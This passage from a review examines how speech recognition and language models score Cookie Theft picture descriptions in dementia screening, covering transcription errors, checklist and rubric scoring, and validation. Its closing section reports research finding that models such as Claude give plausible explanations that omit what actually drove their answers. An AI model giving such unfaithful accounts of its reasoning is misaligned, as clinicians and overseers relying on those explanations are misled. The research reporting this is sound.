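Fine-tuning recovered most of the fillers, but about three in ten were still missing. The training and test clips came from people with dementia, so these figures don't show how well the tuned models transcribe healthy speakers. Errors in healthy speakers' transcripts could lead to false positives. The training data also included much of Pitt, so using these models to transcribe ADReSS would partly test them on voices from their training data.

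### Text that nobody said

Whisper can also add words. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 test on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech from people with aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which the large model produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles.

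In a picture description, a stock phrase after a long silence could make the speaker seem to have lost track of what they were saying. Whisper can also get stuck in a loop and repeat the same words, like the false repetitions that Kleiman had to correct. Loops can affect fluent speakers as well as people who pause. In one task from *Pitfalls and Limits*, patients read out strings of letters, and the fast, fluent readers set off the loops. The WER on that task was 105% for patients without cognitive impairment and 63% for those with dementia.

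*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that changing Whisper's settings reduces invented text only slightly, and that such text became noticeably more common in files longer than 30 seconds. Removing silence beforehand eliminates one of the main triggers. Accurate word timestamps offer another remedy. The CrisperWhisper team tested their model on the AphasiaBank recordings that had made Whisper invent harmful statements. It invented none, but it repeated text in a loop on ten recordings, and the team removed the loops by deleting every word shorter than 50 milliseconds.

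### The examiner's words in the patient's transcript

If diarization fails or the developer leaves it out, the model scores the examiner's words as the patient's. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, Samanta (2026) trained a classifier on the words in automatic ADReSSo transcripts. The terms that most strongly predicted Alzheimer's disease included "tell", "picture", "tell going" and "going picture". Samanta interprets such terms as signs of vagueness and hesitation.

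A simpler explanation is that the two word pairs came from the examiner. Samanta removed common English words before the analysis. Doing the same to the standard instruction, "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture", leaves roughly "tell going picture", which contains both pairs. The published method has no step for separating speakers. The instruction would also take up a larger share of the transcript when the patient says little.

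The same mistake can hide impairment when the score is a count of content units. If the examiner asks "What about the sink?" and the software attributes the question to the patient, the patient is credited with a unit they never mentioned. This error would inflate scores most for the patients who need the most prompting.

### What automatic transcripts did to the scores

Xu and colleagues gave four language models both manual and WhisperX transcripts. The models rated seven abilities, and a classifier used the ratings to separate patients from controls in the ADReSS test set.

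| Model | Accuracy, manual | Accuracy, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The two best models lost little performance, while the small LLaMA model fell to chance level. The differences are uncertain, partly because the test set is small. The published precision and recall for the automatic transcripts are also consistent with 45 speakers, not the full 48, so the two columns probably don't cover exactly the same people.

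Automatic transcripts changed the ratings themselves, which accuracy doesn't show. Claude's average severity rating for picking out important content rose from 0.60 to 0.87 among healthy speakers and from 1.57 to 1.70 among impaired ones. The gap between the groups narrowed, and the rating's correlation with the MMSE weakened from −0.65 to −0.55. Because healthy speakers were rated as more impaired, a cut-off chosen on manual transcripts would flag more of them if the system switched to automatic ones.

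Kang and colleagues trained their classifier on manual transcripts. When they tested it on automatic transcripts instead of manual ones, its accuracy stayed at 88%, but the result changed for eight of the 48 speakers. It missed one patient instead of four and wrongly flagged five healthy people instead of two, so sensitivity rose from 83% to 96% and specificity fell from 92% to 79%. The numbers are small, but the results shifted in the same direction as Claude's ratings. A scorer trained only on clean text can mistake recognition errors for symptoms.

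On the clearer W-ADRC recordings, LLaMA did better with automatic transcripts than with manual ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the recogniser preserved the clinical information because the sound was good. That would explain why automatic transcripts were no worse than careful manual ones, but not why they were better. The improvement was also small. Only one of LLaMA's seven ratings separated the groups by more than chance would explain with automatic transcripts, and none did with manual transcripts.

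Better recognition can also improve a simple classifier. Samanta compared two sizes of Whisper on the ADReSSo training data, and the larger one raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 0.735 to 0.785. The significance test treats 25 overlapping splits of the same 166 people as independent, so it overstates how certain the gain is.

### Recognition errors as a clue to dementia

Some researchers argue that recognition errors can be useful. If a recogniser makes more errors on impaired speech, a classifier trained on its transcripts can learn to treat those errors as evidence of impairment. Li and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy on ADReSS with automatic transcripts and 82.6% with manual ones. Their best result came from a recogniser with a WER of 36%, and a more accurate recogniser led to lower classification accuracy.

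Liu and colleagues tested 36 recognisers with three kinds of classifier and found that transcripts from some recognisers gave better results than manual transcripts. With a classifier built on a pre-trained language model, the best accuracy was 84.6% for automatic transcripts, against 81.7% for manual ones. With a classifier that used simple measures such as sentence length and the share of fillers, the figures were 85.4% and 79.2%. Their explanation is that patients' descriptions were shorter and had higher proportions of fillers and repetitions in the automatic transcripts than in the manual ones, which exaggerated real differences between the groups.

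The evidence for a benefit is weak. Both studies used the 48 ADReSS test speakers, so the gains amount to about two people for Li and colleagues and one to three for Liu and colleagues. Picking the best of 36 recognisers after seeing the test results also favours those that scored well by chance.

Even a real benefit might disappear when recording conditions change. Li and colleagues noticed that some clips were transcribed as single letters such as "i" and "a", which pushed the classifier towards dementia. They listened to the clips and found most of them nearly inaudible, with very quiet speech and a lot of noise. Quiet speech can be a symptom, but a person may also have been sitting too far from the microphone, so a clinic could change its patients' results by moving the microphone.

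The clue also depends on the recogniser. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one fine-tuned version of Whisper gave the 84.6%, while its more accurate successor gave 79.2% with the same kind of classifier. A routine software update could therefore remove the signal that the classifier had learned. Accents also cause recognition errors, so the classifier could wrongly flag healthy people who speak differently from those in the training data. A language model that counts content units or applies a rubric hasn't learned which errors go with dementia, so it treats a word lost in transcription as one the speaker never said.

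### Checking the transcripts

A developer needs manual transcripts of a sample of recordings from the clinics and devices where the system will run. Manual transcription takes about four minutes per minute of audio, according to *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data*. At that rate, 100 English descriptions of average length would take about eight hours, and marking every pause would add to that. Transcribers should work from the audio alone, because people who correct a machine's draft can easily overlook plausible mistakes.

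Manual transcription also needs written rules, because transcribers can tidy speech too. The PARLO transcribers recorded fillers, broken-off words, pauses and changes of speaker, but turned dialect into standard German. Akinrintoyo and colleagues changed "hafta" to "have to". The rules determine whether such changes count as recogniser errors, so word error rates are comparable only when the rules match.

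The developer should then report WER separately for healthy people, people with MCI and people with dementia, because an overall figure can hide a failure in one group. In the letter-reading task from *Pitfalls and Limits*, automatic scores correlated with expert scores at 0.74 overall but at only 0.18 among patients without impairment. Switching to a recogniser that expected only certain words raised the correlation in that group to 0.91, but picture descriptions are too open-ended for that remedy. Counting errors separately for content words, fillers and text inserted into silences does help, since each affects a different part of the score.

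The most direct check is to score the manual and automatic transcripts of each recording with the same model and prompt. A high correlation between the two sets of scores isn't enough, because the correlation would be perfect even if recognition errors lowered every score by two content units. The developer should also report the average change in each diagnostic group and how many people move across the cut-off. Scoring each transcript several times helps to separate the effect of the transcript from the language model's own variation. Choosing the cut-off on automatic transcripts corrects for a shift that is the same for everyone, but no single cut-off can correct for shifts that differ from person to person.

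## Scoring a checklist of picture contents

The most direct measure of a transcript is how much of the picture the speaker mentioned. A human scorer goes down the list of content units and ticks each one that appears. An LLM can do the same if a developer rewrites each unit as a true-or-false question, but researchers were already automating the count before LLMs.

### Counting with keywords

Take this invented description, which has 24 words:

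> There's a boy up on a stool and he's going to fall. The girl wants a cookie. And there's water all over the floor.

Stegmann, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Automated semantic relevance as an indicator of cognitive decline*, wrote a program that searches a transcript for 23 picture elements, accepting synonyms such as "young man" for the boy. It then calculates

$$\text{semantic relevance} = \frac{\text{different picture elements mentioned}}{\text{total words spoken}}$$

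The invented description mentions six elements (boy, stool, falling, girl, cookie and water), so its semantic relevance is 6/24, or 0.25. Semantic relevance is an automatic version of the idea density that Ahmed and colleagues calculated by hand.

Stegmann and colleagues developed the program on recordings from 25 people, some with a motor neuron disease and some with frontotemporal dementia. They then tested it, with the keywords unchanged, on a separate set of more than 2,000 Cookie Theft descriptions. The fully automatic scores correlated with manual scores at 0.84. Most of the disagreement came from finding the elements, not from transcription. The program's scores on manual transcripts correlated with human annotation at 0.87 and with its own scores on automatic transcripts at 0.95. The speech recogniser had been set to favour words that people were likely to use about the picture, which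 probably helped. Several of the researchers worked for or held a stake in Aural Analytics, the company whose app made some of the recordings.

Semantic relevance had a correlation of only 0.38 with the MMSE. One weakness of the ratio is that it favors short descriptions. The invented description leaves out the mother, the sink and the dishes, yet it scores 0.25, well above the average of 0.18 for 75 healthy people who described the picture in a clinic.

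Keyword programs also miss wordings that aren't on their list, and they can't use the rest of the sentence to work out what a word refers to. Ng, Ambadi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Spatio-Semantic Analysis in Picture Description Using Language Models*, replaced the keywords with BERT, a small language model that they trained on 2,783 human-annotated descriptions from 1,352 speakers. They compared the two methods on 256 W-ADRC transcripts held out from training. The number of different units that BERT found correlated with the manual count at 0.94, compared with 0.83 for a keyword dictionary.

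This is a strong result, but to use another picture, a developer would need a new set of annotated descriptions, whereas with an LLM they would need only written questions.

### Turning units into questions

Kleiman gave his 22 questions to human raters as well as LLMs. One of them asks whether the participant described "a sink that is overflowing". The models had to return each explanation and answer (1 for true, 0 for false) in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. An answer might look like this:

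```
{"unit": "sink overflowing",
 "explanation": "The speaker mentions water on the floor but not the sink.",
 "answer": 0}
```

The model writes its explanation before its answer because it generates text in order, so the explanation can influence only what comes after it. Ordinary software then adds up the answers, because LLMs have often counted badly.

Some of Kleiman's prompts included worked examples from two transcripts that he had invented and filled with borderline cases. Because the transcripts were invented, the examples couldn't leak information about the descriptions he used for testing.

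### What each prompting choice changed

Kleiman chose 25 recordings from ADReSSo, 13 from healthy people and 12 from people with Alzheimer's disease. The two groups were similar in age and sex. He scored the transcripts, as did a neuropsychologist and a layperson he had trained for the task. The three then met with a second neuropsychologist and discussed each disagreement until everyone agreed. This consensus was the reference standard, and any answer that differed from it counted as an error.

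He tested five LLMs from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and Llama 3 70B from Meta. The LLM figures below are averages across all five.

| Scorer | Errors per transcript (of 22 answers) |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.20 |
| LLMs without worked examples | 1.58 |
| LLMs with worked examples | 1.25 |
| LLMs with examples, one question at a time | 1.72 |
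| LLMs with examples, median of three runs | 1.19 |

Worked examples cut errors by about a fifth, more than chance would explain. Kleiman considers them especially useful for questions that are unclear or badly phrased. They can also teach a model scoring rules it could not guess.

**Stated reasoning** has no separate comparison in the table because every prompt there asked for explanations. Kleiman dropped the version without explanations because some models then produced output that software couldn't read. When he repaired the format by hand in early tests, the answers contained significantly more errors. Newer reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they may not need the instruction. Reviewers can check the explanations against the transcript, but Kleiman warns that they are rationalisations and may not reveal what produced an answer.

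**Asking one question at a time** gave the worst results, although it was meant to help the model focus. The harm was mostly in the two Claude models. Claude 3 Sonnet made 2.48 errors per transcript this way, while GPT-4o made 1.24. Kleiman suspects that the longer, more complicated prompting made it harder for the models to attend to what mattered. Another possibility is that having the whole list in the prompt helps a model treat similar items, such as "stool tipping over" and "boy falling off the stool", as separate units.

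**Repeated runs** barely helped on average. With three true-or-false answers, the median is the majority vote, which corrects occasional errors but not a misreading the model makes every time. Kleiman therefore recommends a single run to save money, though the saving is small. At the prices he quotes, one run cost about 1.3 cents per transcript with GPT-4o and 8.4 cents with Claude 3 Opus. He also noticed that one GPT-4o run was significantly worse than three others with the same prompt, which is a reason to pay for extra runs when the score will affect a patient.

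### Seven units, worked through

Here is how the invented description should score on seven of the units:

| Did the speaker describe... | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a boy? | True | "a boy" |
| the boy standing on a stool? | True | "up on a stool" |
| the stool tipping over? | False | Only the boy is about to fall |
| the boy falling off the stool? | True | "he's going to fall" |
| the girl taking or being given cookies? | False | She only wants one |
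| the sink overflowing? | False | The speaker never mentions the sink |
| water on the floor? | True | "water all over the floor" |

The correct score is 4 out of 7. A scorer who pictures the scene while reading can easily award 6 by inferring that the boy who falls off the stool probably tipped it over and that the water on the kitchen floor probably came from the sink.

Kleiman found both mistakes in real transcripts. When one speaker said "I thought the kid's going to fall off the stool", human raters and most models commonly gave credit for the stool tipping. When another said "the water's spilling on the floor", one of the three human raters and at least one run of every model gave credit for an overflowing sink. The stool mistake also occurred in reverse. When a third speaker said that the boy's stool was about to fall, one human rater and GPT-4o gave credit for the boy falling as well.

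How often this happens depends partly on the list. The *Content Information Units (Semantic Units) Coding Definitions* treat "boy or stool falling" as one unit, so the scorer doesn't have to decide which is falling. But a speaker who says the boy is "reaching" for the cookies gets no credit for the theft, which requires a word such as "stealing" or "grabbing", while Kleiman's list has a unit for reaching. A developer who borrows a list therefore has to put its rules in the prompt, or the model will use the ordinary meanings of the words.

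### Which units cause the errors

The table below gives the total errors across Kleiman's 25 transcripts on five of the harder questions, averaged over three human raters or three runs of a model with worked examples. The last row gives the average errors per transcript on all 22 questions.

| | Humans | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
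| Reaching for cookies | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Stool tipping over | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Boy falling off | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Girl taking or being given cookies | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Sink overflowing | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Errors per transcript, all units | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1.29 |

People and models had much more trouble scoring actions than objects. Three actions (reaching for cookies, the stool tipping and the girl taking cookies) accounted for 38 of the human raters' 90 total errors.

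The differences between individual models and the humans are less informative. Kleiman made 110 such comparisons, one for each model on each question. Before correction for multiple tests, three were statistically significant, fewer than the five or six expected by chance.

Ng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a far larger sample. They report precision (the share of credited units that the speaker really mentioned) and recall (the share of mentioned units that the software found). For "stool", precision was 96% and recall 98%. For the mother's indifference to the children, they were only 64% and 66%, and her lack of concern about the water was almost as difficult to score. Kleiman left most units of this kind off his list, which made the task easier. "Boy or stool falling" was easy to score as a single unit, with a precision of 93% and a recall of 96%.

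Recall was higher than precision for 22 of the 23 units, so BERT gave undeserved credit more often than it missed credit that a speaker had earned. The confusions that Kleiman describes also add credit. These errors matter for screening because they make an impaired speaker's description look more complete than it was.

### Do the models match human scorers?

Kleiman concludes that the LLMs were about as accurate as the human raters because none of the five differed significantly from them. With 25 transcripts, this is weak evidence of equal accuracy. He calculated that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is roughly 0.7 errors per transcript. It would have had a fair chance of missing a model that made 50% more errors than the humans. To show that a model is as good as a person, a researcher has to set the largest acceptable difference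 beforehand, then show that the confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit.

The reference standard favours the human raters, since each of them helped to set it. Their true error rate is probably higher than 1.20, and the models may compare better than the table suggests. The consensus could also be wrong where all three raters made the same mistake, because the discussion would probably not have caught it. A model that read the transcript correctly would then have been marked wrong. On one question, each of the 15 model runs was marked wrong exactly once. The models may share a misreading, or the consensus may be wrong about one transcript. When every model disagrees with the reference on the same item, someone should reread the transcript.

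The result also applies only to transcripts that a person had corrected. Raw transcripts would contain the recognition errors described in the previous section, and an LLM that receives only text can't replay the recording to check a doubtful word.

An average of 1.2 errors means about 95% of the answers were right, but that is still a large error compared with the difference between impaired and unimpaired speakers, which was only about two units in the study by Ambadi and colleagues. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a group average, but they can still move an individual across a cut-off.

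*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators. GPT-4o answered 38 yes-or-no questions about each description, some on picture contents and others on how the person spoke. It passed the test, with an estimated 90% chance that its answers were at least as good as a person's. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 83% and a Llama 3 model 70%. However, the test used only ten descriptions, and matching the three human annotators is a modest achievement because they agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

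### Newer models and related tasks

All the models Kleiman tested are now more than two years old. He could not include reasoning models because they either didn't exist when he began or couldn't yet return JSON, but he plans to test them on a larger dataset. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer plain misreadings. They may improve less on a unit such as reaching for cookies, where the human raters made the most errors, because the difficulty there seems to come from the scoring rule.

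Results from related tasks are mixed. *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Kleiman, Rader and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of prompt to a test in which people retell a short story. GPT-4o's scores for 28 people correlated with human scores at only about 0.65, even with hand-corrected transcripts. The researchers considered the method premature for clinical use, citing invented content and scores that varied between runs. *Large Language Models’ Ability to Assess Main Concepts in Story Retelling* (2025) reports strong correlations between human scores and those of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 1,760 retellings, from a study of people with aphasia and their conversation partners.

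Accuracy may also depend on how impaired the speaker is. Zhang and Ding (2026), in *Zero-Shot LLM-Based CIU Estimation in Aphasia*, asked locally run LLMs to count the informative words in speech from 60 people with aphasia, without giving the models any examples. The best model's counts correlated with human counts at 0.66 for people with mild aphasia but only 0.19 for people with moderate aphasia. The moderate group had only 15 people, and aphasia affects speech differently from dementia. Still, a scorer that works worst on the most disordered speech would be a serious problem in screening, and an overall error rate would not reveal it. Developers should calculate separate error rates for patients and healthy speakers, which Kleiman's article does not give.

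### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist credits correct content but doesn't penalise wrong content. Someone who mentions a dog and a burning stove that aren't in the kitchen picture loses no points. A developer can add a question about statements that contradict the picture, provided that the prompt lists what the picture contains.

A checklist score also doesn't reflect order or coherence. The invented description would still score 4 out of 7 if the speaker had said its three sentences in reverse, or had returned to the boy five times in between. Software can record the sequence of units instead of ticking each one once, but the sequence is harder to get right. When Ng and colleagues compared BERT's sequences with the human ones, added, missing and swapped units totalled 24% of the number of units actually mentioned.

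Errors in the sequence can create a false sign of impairment. The keyword dictionary from *Automated Extraction of Spatio-Semantic Graphs for Identifying Cognitive Impairment* (2025) picks up some mentions that human annotators skip, but it also tags too many repetitions, especially in impaired speech. Ng and colleagues counted how often speakers mentioned two things in a row from the same quarter of the picture. They compared the groups using an F-value, which increases with the difference between groups relative to the variation within them. The F-value was 5 with human annotation and 51 with the dictionary.

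The count also doesn't measure how much effort a description took. One person may name 12 units in 40 seconds, while another needs three minutes and several prompts to reach the same total. Kleiman removed the examiner's questions from the transcripts, so a unit named only after "do you see anything else?" counted as much as one the speaker volunteered. Recording the time taken and the number of prompts would preserve that difference.

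Finally, a speaker who never noticed the cookies and one who called them "those things" both miss that unit on the checklist, but only the second has shown a problem with finding words. Peled-Cohen and colleagues included vague language among their yes-or-no questions and found it was associated with a dementia diagnosis, but a yes or no doesn't show how vague the speaker was. They also tried ratings from 1 to 5 for some qualities, but these were less consistent and harder to align between people and LLMs.

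## Rating language abilities with a rubric

Vagueness and incoherence come in degrees, which a yes-or-no question can't record but a rubric's severity levels can. Take this invented description, which extends the earlier example of vague wording:

> He's up there getting those things and she wants one. And she's just standing there, and it's all wet. He's up there, he's going to go down.

A strict checklist would credit very little of this. A rubric can also record that the nouns are missing and that "she" switches from the girl to the mother without warning.

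### Seven abilities, four levels

Xu and colleagues took their seven constructs from Cummings' analysis of how Cookie Theft descriptions deteriorate in Alzheimer's disease. A construct is a quality, such as coherence, that a rater has to infer from what a person says or does. This table applies the seven constructs to the invented description.

| Construct | What the model rates | Evidence in the invented description |
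|---|---|---|
| Salience of information | Whether the speaker mentions the most relevant things | No mention of the sink |
| Semantic categories | How specific the words are | "those things" |
| Referential cohesion | Whether pronouns are clear | "she" is the girl, then the mother |
| Causal and temporal relations | Whether events have causes and a logical order | "it's all wet", with no cause |
| Mental state language | Inferences about what the characters think, want or feel | "she wants one", but nothing about the mother's inattention |
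| Structural language and speech | Accuracy and complexity of sounds, grammar and meaning | Simple sentences without obvious errors |
| General cognition and perception | How well the speaker takes in and organises the scene, without repetition | "He's up there", twice |

The model rates each construct as 0 (normal), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe), then writes a paragraph summarising the speaker's problems. Clinical experts had added notes to the manual transcripts to mark errors and repetitions. The researchers removed these notes before scoring because they would have given away some of the answers, and kept only the pause marks.

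The prompt ends with five worked examples, based on five DementiaBank descriptions that Cummings had analysed. Xu and colleagues converted her comments into severity ratings, and a senior speech-language pathologist (a clinician who treats communication disorders) reviewed them. The four levels have one-word labels, so the examples have to show where "mild" ends and "moderate" begins. The five examples contain only 35 ratings for 28 combinations of construct and level. Cummings' article is about patients with Alzheimer's disease, so the examples may not have shown the models what a healthy description looks like.

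For each rating, the model also has to give a reason and quote the transcript. Software can check that each quotation appears there word for word, which catches invented evidence. But poor ratings for salience and mental state language rest largely on omissions, such as a speaker not mentioning the sink, and no quotation can show an omission. To check those ratings, a reviewer has to read the whole transcript.

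### How well the ratings separate patients from controls

Xu and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The two averages are $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, the group sizes are $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the pooled standard deviation is $s$. The term in brackets corrects a slight overestimate in small samples and is almost exactly 1 here. When $g$ is 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart.

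These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on manual transcripts from the Pitt corpus. The table shows $g$ as a positive number.

| Construct | Healthy average | Impaired average | Hedges' $g$ | Correlation with MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of information | 0.60 | 1.57 | 1.15 | −0.65 |
| Semantic categories | 0.65 | 1.51 | 1.05 | −0.62 |
| General cognition and perception | 0.94 | 1.96 | 1.04 | −0.61 |
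| Structural language and speech | 1.11 | 1.96 | 0.95 | −0.62 |
| Referential cohesion | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.88 | −0.62 |
| Causal and temporal relations | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Mental state language | 1.48 | 2.05 | 0.53 | −0.39 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a $g$ of 1.15 would mean that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen healthy one about 79% of the time. For mental state language, the figure would be about 65%. The correlations are negative because more severe ratings go with lower MMSE scores, and pooling patients with controls inflates them.

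The two best constructs, salience and semantic categories, are close to what a checklist already measures, which is whether the speaker mentioned the important things and named them. The two weakest constructs involve causes and mental states, which are harder to capture with a checklist. Xu and colleagues did not compare their ratings with a content-unit count, so it is unclear how much the rubric adds to such a count.

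It is also unclear whether the seven ratings measure different things. Five of them correlate with the MMSE at almost the same strength, between −0.61 and −0.65. That could happen if one overall impression of the transcript drove most of the ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect in human raters. The correlations between the seven ratings would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

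The severity labels can't be taken literally either. On mental state language, healthy speakers received an average rating of 1.48 from Claude, about halfway between "mild" and "moderate", and 2.24 from GPT-4o, slightly above "moderate". A clinician who read "moderate" for this ability in a GPT-4o report would need to know that healthy people typically get that rating too. Developers therefore need to collect ratings from healthy speakers with the exact model and prompt they plan to use, and report how each new rating compares with them.

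### From seven ratings to one decision

Xu and colleagues classified speakers by feeding the seven ratings into XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. With Claude's ratings, this classifier reached 85% accuracy on ADReSS, at a sensitivity of 0.79. GPT-4o's ratings gave the same sensitivity. With either model's ratings, salience and semantic categories influenced the classifications most.

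The researchers acknowledge that classifiers built on BERT have done better, but argue that clinicians can understand ratings with explanations more easily than a black box. The method does let a clinician read why Claude rated someone's pronouns as moderately impaired, but it doesn't explain why the trees classified a particular set of seven ratings as "dementia". A simple weighted sum would be easier to follow, and with only seven inputs it might not be much less accurate.

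The evidence is much weaker for mild impairment. Privacy rules prevented Xu and colleagues from giving Claude the W-ADRC recordings, whose patients are mostly mild cases. They instead trained a simple statistical model to predict Claude's ratings from Pitt transcripts and ran it on the W-ADRC manual transcripts. Hedges' $g$ fell to between 0.19 and 0.55, and only salience and referential cohesion differed significantly between the groups. The drop is probably due partly to milder impairment and partly to the model's imperfect imitation of Claude. Fine-tuning the small LLaMA model on Claude's answers worked even worse. How well Claude's own ratings would detect mild impairment remains unknown.

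### What the pathologists accepted and what they rejected

Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed Claude's output for ten Pitt recordings. Six recordings came from patients with MMSE scores between 3 and 23, and four from controls who scored at least 27. The pathologists rated their agreement with each output from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.99.

This figure measures how acceptable the reviewers found Claude's output, not whether they would have given the same ratings themselves. Xu and colleagues showed them the diagnosis and MMSE score along with the transcript and the output. A reviewer who knows that a speaker has Alzheimer's disease and an MMSE score of 8 already expects severe ratings. The reviewers also didn't have to give ratings of their own, so someone who would have chosen "mild" could easily accept "moderate". They gave only one agreement score per recording, so we can't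 tell which of the seven ratings they doubted.

Agreement averaged 4.3 for the controls and 3.8 for the patients. It was lowest, at 3.25, for a patient with an MMSE score of 22, the sort of milder case that screening is meant to find. One recording proves little, but it is a reason to include many more such cases in the next review. In a stronger design, pathologists would apply the rubric to each transcript before seeing the diagnosis or the model's output. Researchers could then compare the pathologists' ratings with the model's on each construct, and with each other's to see how much agreement is possible.

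The pathologists' written objections are more useful than the average. They fall into four groups.

**Informal speech.** Claude treated forms such as "outta" and "hafta", and sentences with words left out, as signs of impairment. This made four of the seven ratings too severe. Many healthy people talk this way, and Claude could also rate dialect speakers too severely for the same reason. The rating also depends on the transcriber, because some write "have to" where others keep "hafta".

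**Mental states.** Several pathologists objected that leaving out mental states is not necessarily a deficit, because the examiner asks people to say what they see going on, not what the mother is thinking. Claude often gave healthy speakers a 2 for this omission, which helps explain why this construct separated the groups least. The rating still contains some information, since impaired speakers scored worse on average, but it makes little sense to call it "moderate" impairment when speakers leave out something they weren't asked for.

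When rating causes and order, Claude was sometimes too lenient and missed severe problems with the sequence of events. Xu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models tend to assume causal links. A model that fills in a missing cause could credit someone with describing an overflowing sink when they mentioned only water on the floor.

The pathologists found the definitions of salience and general cognition too loose. Claude sometimes marked a speaker down under one construct for a problem that belonged under another, so a single flaw could count twice. Such double counting would also produce the kind of halo effect that the similar correlations suggest.

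A developer could reduce some of these problems by changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore informal pronunciation and adding a healthy speaker's description to the examples. These changes would need testing on new transcripts, because a rule that makes the model more lenient with healthy speakers may also make it miss real impairment.

### Testing one impairment at a time

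In *Automated Detection of Cognitive-Linguistic Impairments from Connected Speech* (2026), Jamali Dogahe, Duffy and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic analysed 1,013 picture descriptions, using speech-language pathologists' annotations of five types of impairment as the reference standard. After matching on age and gender, they had 102 people with at least one type of impairment and 204 controls.

The team did not prompt an LLM for ratings. They used language models to calculate two quantities. The first is surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it:

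$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

After "the boy is standing on a", the word "stool" has low surprisal and "are" has high surprisal. The second quantity, semantic deviation, measures how far the meaning of a whole description is from the average description given by healthy people. The team also used conventional measures such as the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

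They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the problem scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Problem marked by pathologists | Measures used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | Surprisal | 0.93 |
| Nonspecific terms | Semantic deviation | 0.79 |
| Other cognitive-communication deficits | Surprisal and semantic deviation | 0.75 |
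| Semantic errors | Surprisal and variety of vocabulary | 0.71 |
| Repeated words or phrases | Type-token ratio | 0.71 |

Surprisal works best for grammar, probably because a grammatical error usually puts an unlikely word in a particular place. "He's getting those things" is vague, but each word is likely. To detect that vagueness, software has to compare the description with what healthy people say about the same picture.

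These figures come from a short conference abstract that doesn't report how many of the 102 people had each problem, so the 0.93 could be based on only a few speakers. The figures will also be somewhat optimistic if the team chose the best measures for each problem after seeing the results. Still, the design shows how well the software detects each impairment, and researchers could use the same kind of annotations to test a rubric's ratings.

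### Whether an explanation shows how the score arose

Claude's written reasons helped the pathologists say what was wrong with its ratings, but those reasons may not describe how Claude produced the ratings. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer.

An LLM can write a convincing explanation for an answer it didn't produce. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash recordings with their correct labels and asked it to explain each label. Neurologists rated the explanations 4.56 for clinical relevance and 4.70 for how well the recording supported them, apparently out of 5. When Gemini had to choose among three labels itself, it was right only 39% of the time on one of the two Chinese datasets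 the recordings came from.

Cui and colleagues then trained a smaller speech model to classify speakers and write similar explanations. The neurologists, who didn't know the correct labels, scored its explanations at 4.36 and 4.71. Yet the model classified only about 58% of the Cookie Theft descriptions in the team's Beijing dataset correctly. Explanations of wrong classifications got lower relevance scores than explanations of correct ones, so the quality of an explanation is some evidence of whether the classification is right. But many of the explanations that the neurologists found well supported must have been for wrong classifications.

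In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness more directly. They removed one piece of information at a time from medical exam questions, ran each version 50 times and measured how much the answers changed. They then compared these effects with how often the model's explanations mentioned each piece of information. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.59. The version tested was a few months older than the one Xu and colleagues used. In a question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

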